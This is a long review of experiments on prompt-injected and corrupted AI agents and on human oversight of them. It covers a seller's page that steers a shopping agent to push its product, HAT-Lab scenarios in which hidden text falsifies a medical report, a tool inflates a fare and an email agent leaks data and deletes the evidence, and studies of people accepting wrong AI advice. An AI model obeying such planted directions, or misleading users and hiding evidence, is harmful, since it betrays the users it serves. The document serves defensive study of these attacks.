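Its text gives every user's agent the same general directions, which are to keep the product at the centre of its advice, connect what it knows about the user with features the product really has, and offer follow-up help, such as a setup checklist. The seller doesn't know why a given customer might want the product, but the customer's agent can work that out.

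The team wrote synthetic tasks about shopping, travel, software, research and running an organisation. The 24 task families each had two user profiles and three difficulty levels, giving 144 task blocks per condition. In each block, the agent had three options with public descriptions of their strengths, limits and cost. Depending on the difficulty level, the seller's product was better than, comparable to or worse than the others, but it always met the user's core requirements.

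GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models took turns as the simulated user: GPT-5 itself, two other American models (Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and three Chinese ones (GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The team ran every block both with neutral text and with the seller's full directions. They used three existing environments for proactive agents, which offer help without waiting for a request. In PARE, the agent can consult the user's notes. ProPerSim retrieves memories about the user for the agent. TGL first decides whether to activate the agent. The agent could make one proposal, and the simulated user then made one decision. Only an explicit choice of the seller's product counted as authorization.

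| Environment | Agent recommended the product, neutral → attack | Simulated user authorized it, neutral → attack | Average gain in authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% | 77.4 points |
| TGL | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% | 47.0 points |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% | 33.7 points |

Authorization rose in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user. The 77.4-point rise in PARE needs careful interpretation because the seller's directions both promoted one product and got the agent to personalise its advice. Under neutral text, the agent hardly ever used the user's notes when it recommended the product. Personalisation might have made a recommendation of any product more convincing.

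In ProPerSim, the agent already tied its recommendations to the user's circumstances when it wasn't under attack, so the gain of 33.7 points there is probably a better guide to assistants that routinely personalise. Most of that gain came from the agent recommending the product about twice as often. The share of those recommendations that simulated users accepted rose only from 73% to about 80%.

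Wang and colleagues then tested the directions separately, with GPT-5 as both assistant and user. In PARE, telling the agent to focus on the product raised authorization from 11.8% to 43.8%. Also telling it to offer follow-up help made it recommend the product almost every time, but authorization fell to 34.0%. Replacing the follow-up direction with one to link the product to the user's needs raised authorization to 79.9%, and all three directions together raised it to 88.2%. In ProPerSim, the direction to link the product to the user's needs added only 4.9 points, presumably because the agent was already making such links.

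The team tested whether the link itself was persuasive or just made the proposals more detailed. They took 43 PARE cases in which the product was comparable to its rivals and showed different versions of each proposal to a user simulated by GPT-5. Without the link, the user accepted 24 of the original proposals at 446 words, 26 when they were expanded to 970 words, and eight when they were cut to 239. With a correct link between product and user, it accepted 39 of the 43 at 338 words. The user rejected every proposal whose product configuration did not match its needs, regardless of length.

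The linked proposals came from separate runs of the agent, so they may have differed in other ways. But length doesn't explain the result, since the most successful proposals were shorter than the originals.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to find a new packaging supplier, and one supplier's page contains directions of this kind. The assistant reports that this supplier delivers before eight in the morning, which suits the firm's warehouse, and offers to fill in the account application. She confirms the delivery times but doesn't learn that another supplier delivers just as early and charges less. Checking the assistant's statements wouldn't reveal this, because they are all true. She would have to compare the suppliers herself, which is the job she gave the assistant.

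The harm in this experiment had a limit, because even the worst product met the user's core requirements, and simulated users chose weaker products less often than strong ones. The choice of assistant also matters, since GPT-5 was the most easily compromised of the three OpenAI models in the *INFUSE* comparison. Wang and colleagues studied what happens once an agent follows a seller's directions, and did not try to estimate how many current agents would follow them.

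### A model in the customer's place

Simulated users let a team run thousands of decisions cheaply, but the results depend heavily on which model simulates the user. Under neutral text in TGL, the agent recommended the seller's product about equally often to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Opus accepted 3% of those recommendations and Gemini accepted 77%. Because the acceptance rate can vary this much between models, there is little reason to think that any of the six models shows how often people would accept. Authorization rose with all six, which is better evidence that the directions are persuasive than the size of any one increase.

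The simulated users also had an easy job, with one proposal to consider, no money of their own at stake and no other work waiting. A model reads all 970 words of a long proposal, while a person may stop after the second paragraph. The GPT-5 user caught every mismatched configuration, but a busy customer might well miss them. People also have defences that the models lack, such as remembering a bad experience with a supplier or asking a colleague. Real acceptance could therefore be higher or lower, and Wang and colleagues say that their rates are not estimates of how real users behave.

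The team also tested longer conversations of up to five exchanges, in which the simulated user could object and the agent could answer. The outsider's goals included getting the user to attend an event or take on unpaid work. The agent materially supported the outsider's goal in 92% of the 25 tasks, up from 32%. The simulated user's full approval rose from two tasks (8%) to six (24%), which are too few to support a firm conclusion.

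The main experiment's figures for what the agent recommended are more reliable. The agent made its proposal before the simulated user replied, so the rise in PARE, from 42.9% to 99.8%, does not depend on how realistic that user was.

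## Experiments with people whose agent had been compromised

Li and colleagues replaced the simulated user with real people. They built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform where participants do everyday and professional tasks with an agent that the researchers have corrupted. In their study, published in February 2026, 303 people did three tasks each, in sessions of about 40 minutes.

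The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Of these, 89% had a university degree, 39% worked in IT or another technical job, and 51% used language models every day. Before the tasks, 76% said they often checked what AI systems gave them.

The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In trial runs, the attacks changed its behaviour as intended 98.9% of the time. Nearly every participant therefore had a compromised agent, which let the experiment focus on how people responded.

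### Nine corrupted tasks

The scenarios cover what an agent perceives, what it remembers and what it does.

| Part of the agent | Task | Source of the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Write cover letters | A job advertisement | A foreign spelling appears in a letter |
| Perception | Choose a job candidate | One candidate's CV | The agent overrates that candidate |
| Perception | Write a medical report | The patient's questionnaire | The agent reports far too high a risk |
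| Perception | Assess a programmer's code | Comments in the code | The agent misjudges the code |
| Perception | Answer a question from the web | A page in the search results | The agent stops searching and invents citations |
| Memory | Find a software library | A guide in the agent's knowledge base | The agent recommends a malicious package |
| Memory | Book a health appointment, then a flight | Poor separation between the two tasks | Health details end up in the flight booking |
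| Memory | Answer email | An incoming message | The agent sends out private data and deletes the evidence |
| Action | Compare two ride services | The description of a tool | The agent adds $10 to one service's fare |

In the medical task, the participant receives a patient's answers to a standard depression questionnaire and asks the agent for a report. Hidden text in the file makes the agent get the score wrong, so it reports that the patient is at dangerously high risk when the patient is not severely depressed. The questionnaire has nine questions, so a participant could add up the answers in a minute. Participants reported something odd in 7.3% of these tasks.

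The ride task is harder to check. The participant asks for the best way to travel, and the agent compares two services and recommends the cheaper one. The comparison is clear and well reasoned, but one fare is $10 too high. Rereading the comparison won't reveal the error, so the participant, like the bookkeeper with her forged invoice, would have to look up the fare elsewhere.

The flight booking involved no attacker at all, so that scenario tests whether people catch an agent's own fault.

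### How many people noticed

Each participant saw one of three warnings. After the tasks, Li and colleagues asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | People in the results | Noticing rate |
|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer shown once, at the start | 183 | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every answer | 60 | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupts the task until the person acknowledges it | 60 | 25.0% |

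Far fewer people could describe what had gone wrong. The rate of correct identification was 2.7% with the disclaimer and apparently 17.2% with the alert, although the paper in one place calls both figures noticing rates.

These are probably shares of tasks, not of people. Li and colleagues report that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, noticed an attack, while the average noticing rate across the three groups was 14.1%. The two figures are consistent if the 85 people noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. A typical participant therefore missed all three attacks, but it would be wrong to conclude that more than nine in ten people did.

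The disclaimer may have failed mainly because people didn't read it. Only 24% of those who got it confirmed they had seen it. The alert was hard to miss and appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so it is more surprising that so few people in that group noticed the attack. A commercial product would have to detect the attack before it could show such an alert, and the tests on agents suggest this is difficult.

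The alert seemed to help most where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for rides and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and give them something they can easily check. That is sensible advice, but if the 60 people in the alert group were spread evenly, only about 20 did each task, so 15% would be three people.

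The reported group sizes are also inconsistent. According to the description of the method, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results are for groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the researchers added or moved people after the random assignment, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

At face value, the results show that the disclaimer did clearly worse than the reminder. The gap between them is about 3.5 standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. The gap between the reminder and the alert is only about 1.1 standard errors, so the study does not show that interrupting people with an alert works better than reminding them.

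The questions may also have affected the answers. In the sample questionnaire for the cover letters, participants say whether they noticed anything, and two questions later they learn that somebody had manipulated one of the letters. Anyone who filled in such a questionnaire for each task in turn would have known about the attacks by the second questionnaire, which would tend to raise the noticing rate.

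### Noticing and refusing

In the medical task, participants failed to report over 92% of attacks, which Li and colleagues describe as having "still got through". But a person may notice nothing and still prefer a different job candidate, or may spot a strange spelling and send the letter anyway. In the email task, the agent had already sent the data and deleted the evidence, so a participant who noticed nothing had not necessarily approved anything. We therefore can't infer from HAT-Lab's noticing rates how likely a person is to accept bad advice.

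The same difficulty affects another of the paper's conclusions, that people know which tasks are risky but do not act on that knowledge. Participants rated the medical attack as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5. But in the sample questionnaire, participants learn of the attack immediately before they rate its severity, so a high rating is hindsight and is weak evidence of what they knew while working.

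### Why people missed the attacks

Li and colleagues used the participants' comments and answers to identify six patterns of thought:

1. Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrate on finishing the task and have no attention left for risks.
2. Partial verification: they check the first few results and, if those are right, trust the rest.
3. Utility override: they find the agent so useful that they set their worries aside.
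4. Transparency preference: they take a warning as the sign of a well-run system.
5. Algorithmic adherence: they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
6. Vigilance degradation: they become less careful after good experiences.

The paper argues that these patterns reinforce one another, as people discover how useful the agent is, check less, and finally hand over their judgement altogether. The quotations illustrate each pattern, but they come from different people after a single session, so they can't show that anyone went through that sequence.

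The ratings give the fourth pattern some support. Among participants who noticed nothing, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often said they now trusted AI systems more. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who missed the attacks also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed something did (4.59 versus 3.96 on a five-point scale). A warning could therefore backfire by reassuring the people it fails to alert. Every group had some kind of warning, though, so the study can't show how much trust would have changed without one.

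People who distrusted the agent's output were more likely to notice an attack (23% compared with 7%). Li and colleagues see this as evidence for a "security mindset". However, participants rated their trust in the output after seeing it. Someone who had just found an invented citation would naturally give a low rating, so noticing the attack may have caused the distrust. In the same analysis, general trust in AI, measured before the tasks, made no difference to the noticing rate (8.2% with low trust and 8.3% with high trust).

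### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) studied dark patterns, which are website designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. A typical example is a pre-ticked box that gives consent to sharing personal data. The experiment recorded both what people did and what they noticed.

The team built mock shopping, social media and video websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did 16 tasks, eight alone and eight while supervising Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI. They supervised by watching a recording of Operator at work. They could let it continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task, which counted as disagreement. Nobody had told them the study was about manipulation.

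On a simple average of the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% of the time when they supervised. The largest changes and the two declines were:

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% |
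| Demand for unnecessary personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| False claims about what other people chose | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows 10 improvements, four ties and two declines. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result changes a task's score by about nine percentage points. The two declines could easily be due to chance.

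It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from supervision. Operator was the most careful of the six agents the team tested. On its own, it had avoided 11 of the dark patterns and had stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors did worse when Operator had needed them to decide. They avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average in those five tasks, compared with 98% in the other 11. That was still better than the 33% that people managed alone on the same five designs.

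Supervisors who avoided a manipulation often did not recognise it. Many stopped the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. HAT-Lab's noticing rates may therefore understate how well people can protect themselves.

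That defence depends on seeing the agent's steps. Participants watched Operator click through each page, while the bookkeeper sees only a finished payment with a summary. People also lose little by abandoning a task in an experiment, but somebody who stops whenever the agent surprises them in a real job may not get much done.

Supervising Operator also led people to stop looking at the rest of the page. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said about the products Operator had passed over. Another accepted the trash bags Operator had chosen, then went back to the website, saw that they might be too small, and decided against them. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why Operator had made its choices. One of them assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

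The figures are weaker evidence of this narrowing than the interviews are. The difference between 66% and 59% is only about 1.4 standard errors, even if every task counts as an independent observation.

### Comparing corrupted agents with honest ones

HAT-Lab has no group with an uncompromised agent, so it can't show how many people would have reported something odd even without an attack. No direct replication appears to exist yet, but newer and older experiments provide some of the missing comparisons.

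Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book that they would actually receive, and randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a shopping agent running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

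| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Agent that lists sponsored books first but describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Agent with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Agent with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

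Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scores zero.

The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no better than the rest. Telling the agent to promote them raised their share by 34 points compared with a neutral agent. When the agent also hid its intent, the gain fell to 14 points, but fewer people noticed the promotion. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would apparently have to accept a smaller effect.

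These results support Wang and colleagues' main finding, from simulated users, that an agent working for a seller can change what its user chooses. The experiment differs from an attack through planted content in two ways. First, the promotional instructions came from whoever ran the agent, so the experiment shows what happens after an agent has started serving someone else. Second, a sponsored book is not necessarily a bad choice. Participants could exchange their book for a $1 bonus, and about two-thirds preferred the money whichever agent they had used. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive agent.

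The experiment also gives a rough idea of how often people suspect an agent that is not trying to persuade them. The published figures imply that 10% to 12% of participants reported bias in the first two conditions, where only the order of the books favoured the sponsor. Most of the books these participants named as promoted were not sponsored. HAT-Lab's 8.6% is no higher, so it may include people who would have doubted any agent. The 2.7% who could describe the attack are better evidence of detection.

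However, the results depend on how researchers ask. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with a neutral agent or one of two covertly manipulative ones. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives. In the financial discussions, 13.2% and 28.9% of people with the manipulative agents mentioned such motives, compared with nobody who had the neutral agent. Even so, 86.8% and 78.9% called the manipulative agents helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent.

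A smaller and older experiment compared people who had a corrupted assistant with people who had none. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Ten used a tool that wrote code on request, ten used a tool that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had trained the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code. This is how many developers in two of the groups handed in insecure code:

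| Part of the work | With the code-writing tool | Without an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 10 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Encryption method | 8 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Database query | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In the database task, nine of the ten developers with the code-writing tool accepted the poisoned suggestion, but nine of the ten without a tool made the same kind of mistake on their own. In the other tasks, developers with the tool did much worse than those without one. The groups were tiny and the model was far weaker than today's coding agents, but Oh and colleagues recorded the code people submitted, which is a closer measure of approval than asking people what they noticed, as HAT-Lab did.

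### Does expertise protect?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which professionals notice fewer attacks than other people. With the disclaimer, 69 professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and 114 general users noticed 9.6%. Each person did three tasks. If the tasks count as independent observations, the gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The professionals also did slightly worse in the other two groups, but combining all three groups raises the gap to only about 1.4 standard errors.

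The study also doesn't really compare experts with beginners. The "domain professionals" had technical jobs, but most of the scenarios, such as those about cover letters and taxi fares, had nothing to do with their work. In the scenario about software libraries, where their knowledge should have helped, they noticed none of the attacks, while general users noticed 8.1%. But the researchers steered the programming scenarios towards people with technical jobs or more than three years of coding experience, so some of the "general users" there may have been competent programmers.

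The result for education is stronger. People with a master's degree or a doctorate noticed 4.6% of the attacks, and people with less education noticed 10.7%. The reported p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if education made no difference, is 0.0028. Li and colleagues tested ten such factors, which makes a false positive more likely, but this result would remain significant even with the usual 0.05 threshold divided by ten, which is a strict correction. The result is harder to explain. More educated participants may have been older, and older participants noticed fewer attacks. They may also have done different scenarios, since the researchers assigned some scenarios by background. A degree is also a poor measure of whether someone can check a medical score or a fare.

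Oh and colleagues found no clear benefit from expertise, but the groups were too small to establish whether it helps. Of the eight security experts who had a poisoned tool, none produced a secure encryption key, while two of the 12 other developers did. Several experts knew about the risks but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. With the code-writing tool, two of the four experts avoided the insecure system command, compared with one of the six others.

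The newest evidence goes against the paradox. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people supervise a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had planted a defect in the agent's code that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants had to find these defects without any warning, and the scenario included no attacker.

They missed 43 of the 71 defects. Skill in the programming language made a visible difference:

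| Self-rated skill in Python | People | Hidden defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that practice in delegating work is not a substitute for understanding it. But the beginner and advanced groups were small, and the statistical evidence for the trend is modest (p = 0.041).

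Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where the checking went wrong. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the compulsory tests. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily show that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they looked at it without realising what it meant.

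So expertise probably helps when it tells a person what to check. It would help the bookkeeper less if she could only check the payment against a forged invoice, because the two would match no matter who compared them.

### What the experiments agree on, and the limits of artificial tasks

In most of these experiments, the majority of people overlooked the corruption when nothing drew their attention to it. Their confidence was also a poor predictor of whether they noticed it. HAT-Lab participants who were confident they could spot problems noticed 8.0% of the attacks, while the less confident noticed 8.9%. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect. A firm therefore can't tell whether its staff are checking an agent properly by asking how confident they are.

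How often people would miss an attack at work is much less certain. All the HAT-Lab participants called the tasks at least moderately realistic, but a participant who recommends the wrong job candidate doesn't have to work with that person. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious one more carefully. Several of Tang's participants did not want an agent to spend their money. Real consequences would probably make people more careful than they were in these studies.

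People at work also know things that participants don't. The bookkeeper may remember that a supplier has always used the same bank, or that its owner never writes on a Sunday. A participant playing a project manager for 15 minutes has no such memories and can only go by what is on the screen.

Other differences probably make experimental results too optimistic. Every HAT-Lab task contained a problem, while most of an agent's work in an office does not. Early evidence from Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that people become less attentive after seeing correct work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop may be exaggerated, but the bookkeeper's assistant might handle hundreds of genuine invoices between forgeries.

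## Experiments in which people received wrong AI advice

People can accept bad advice from an AI system even when no attacker is involved. Researchers study this by putting an error into the system's answer themselves and recording who follows it. Everyone in the test group can receive the error, so the result does not depend on whether an agent would have found or adopted planted content.

Some people would have been wrong without the advice, so measuring the effect of wrong advice requires a comparison group that gets no advice. Comparing people who got wrong advice with people who got right advice usually shows a larger effect, because the difference combines the harm of the wrong advice with the benefit of the right advice.

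### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026) made both comparisons in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot. For each puzzle, it gave a short explanation with either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random. The first experiment had 359 participants, about a third of whom had no chatbot.

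| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone. Accuracy was almost 40 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, but 25 of those points were the benefit of right advice over working alone. People opened the chatbot for about half of the puzzles. If it had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't open it, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did.

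People who opened the chatbot gave its wrong answer 79.8% of the time, but the chatbot did not cause all of those errors. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one they were most likely to think of themselves.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The experiments clearly show that people adopted the chatbot's answers, but they provide weaker evidence that people did so with minimal scrutiny. For example, someone could think hard about the bat-and-ball problem, arrive at the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then find that the chatbot agrees.

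OWASP expects attackers to impose false deadlines. The second experiment tested a similar pressure by giving some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They made more mistakes overall than people with no time limit, but followed wrong advice about as often (72.3% versus 74.6%). However, a deadline on one puzzle is a much milder burden than a queue of 300 approval requests.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned a bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender, but the comparison with working alone is less encouraging:

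| Puzzles solved correctly | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot gives the wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Cost of wrong advice | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

The bonus and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general but did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. That harm may even have grown, though each participant did only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between 11.7 and 18.7 points could easily be chance. The bookkeeper would also rarely get such quick feedback, since she might not learn that a payment had gone astray until the supplier complained weeks later.

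### Physicians with deliberately wrong recommendations

Professionals might do better on questions from their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

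Physicians with the flawed set chose the right main diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 points (95% confidence interval, 10.0 to 26.6). They also scored lower on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning, at 73.3% compared with 84.9%.

These figures average over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors did not affect those three, the raw 14.4-point gap comes from a gap of about 29 points on the cases with wrong advice. The physicians would then still have got about 62% of those cases right, because they either rejected the recommendation or never consulted it.

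Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but part of it may exist because some physicians lacked the help of a correct recommendation and missed diagnoses they would also have missed alone. The trial cannot separate these explanations because no group worked without AI. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped. It does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice.

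### Skimming and copying

Unlike puzzles and written cases, which end in a single answer, much office work consists of asking an assistant for text and then editing it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people from two universities doing this with a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to defend them when challenged.

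| Task, 15 minutes each | Planted errors | How participants could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking | Common sense |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | The article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong prices | A web search |

Participants did the ranking task once with the chatbot and once without it, and ranked the items significantly worse with it. Liu and colleagues give no effect size. Participants did the other two tasks only with the chatbot, so those scores measure only how many planted errors stayed in their work.

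The team logged every click, scroll and paste, and used software to group similar stretches of activity. In the trip task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs without editing them. People who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and often changed the text afterwards. In the summary task, the careful participants tended to start by reading the article. One less careful participant pasted it into the chatbot, gave the result a "rough review" and found it "basically consistent with the article".

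This link between copying and overreliance partly follows from how the study measured overreliance. If a paragraph contains three planted errors, anyone who pastes it whole gets three errors in their text, however carefully they read it. The researchers also set the time limit so that people would need the chatbot to finish, and those short of time may have copied more and checked less. The study therefore does not show that making copying harder would reduce errors. Its logs are more useful as a possible warning sign, because a company could detect copying without knowing which answers were wrong.

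Some people did become suspicious. In the ranking task, nine participants paused, then wrote and rewrote a question to the chatbot, and generally accepted its answer. One reported discussing a disagreement with it and wrote that "it convinced me". Similarly, if the bookkeeper asks her assistant whether it is sure about an account number, it may give her a more convincing argument for the wrong one.

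### Certainty and length

An AI system's tone can mislead people even when the system has some information about its own reliability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared two kinds of confidence in experiments with 301 people. Model confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being right, which users normally don't see. Human confidence is a reader's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, based only on the model's text.

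The researchers measured how well the models' confidence and people's confidence in the models' answers each separated right answers from wrong ones. The score, called the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The three models scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 59% and 60%. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

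Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations separately. An answer could begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For one model, the median long explanation was 115 words and the median short one was 34.

The wording had a strong effect on readers. In the subset of cases where it matched the model's internal confidence, they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not become more accurate, because most of them lacked the knowledge to find better answers.

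Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence without making them any better at spotting errors. Readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty. These were older models, including GPT-3.5, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently. But a reader who takes length as a sign of care could make the same mistake with any model.

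*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident a model was in parts of its answer. The highlighting lowered people's trust, even when some of it indicated high confidence. Perhaps it reminded them that the answer could be wrong.

### False explanations

The content of an explanation, as well as its length, can persuade people. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate how true news headlines or trivia statements seemed, from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

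A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a false explanation shifted these ratings by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. The label therefore accounted for roughly 70% of the combined effect.

In the paper's best-known finding, false explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. Some of the difference may exist because a person who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a false one.

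People believed false headlines less when the false explanation gave a reason that did not support its conclusion. Scoring well on a test of careful thinking gave no clear protection. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a false explanation.

The trivia questions deserve some caution. In one example, Danry and colleagues treat the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This does not affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

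### Visible sources

Readers can use citations to check an AI answer, but citations can also make them think they don't need to. Li and Aral showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. References and links increased trust just as much when the links were broken or the references were invented. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also found that randomly chosen citations increased trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

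These two experiments measured trust. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did with the answers, and their results seem more favorable to showing sources. They gave each of 308 people eight hard factual questions from a set of 12, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

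| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The agreement levels in this table are unusual because the team chose questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers more tempting than the right ones. The changes in agreement when explanations or sources were added are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though people clicked on a link in only 22% to 28% of cases.

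Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that were generally accurate, so participants who followed a link could find that the page contradicted the AI system. Many said that they trusted the page when this happened. Li and Aral's experiment used invented references, which participants could not use to correct the AI system in this way. Sources therefore seem to help when they are independent of the error and somebody reads them. Even the real sources, however, made people more confident in their final answers when the AI system was wrong (5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 without sources).

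Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 wrong explanations did. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

### Rejecting good advice

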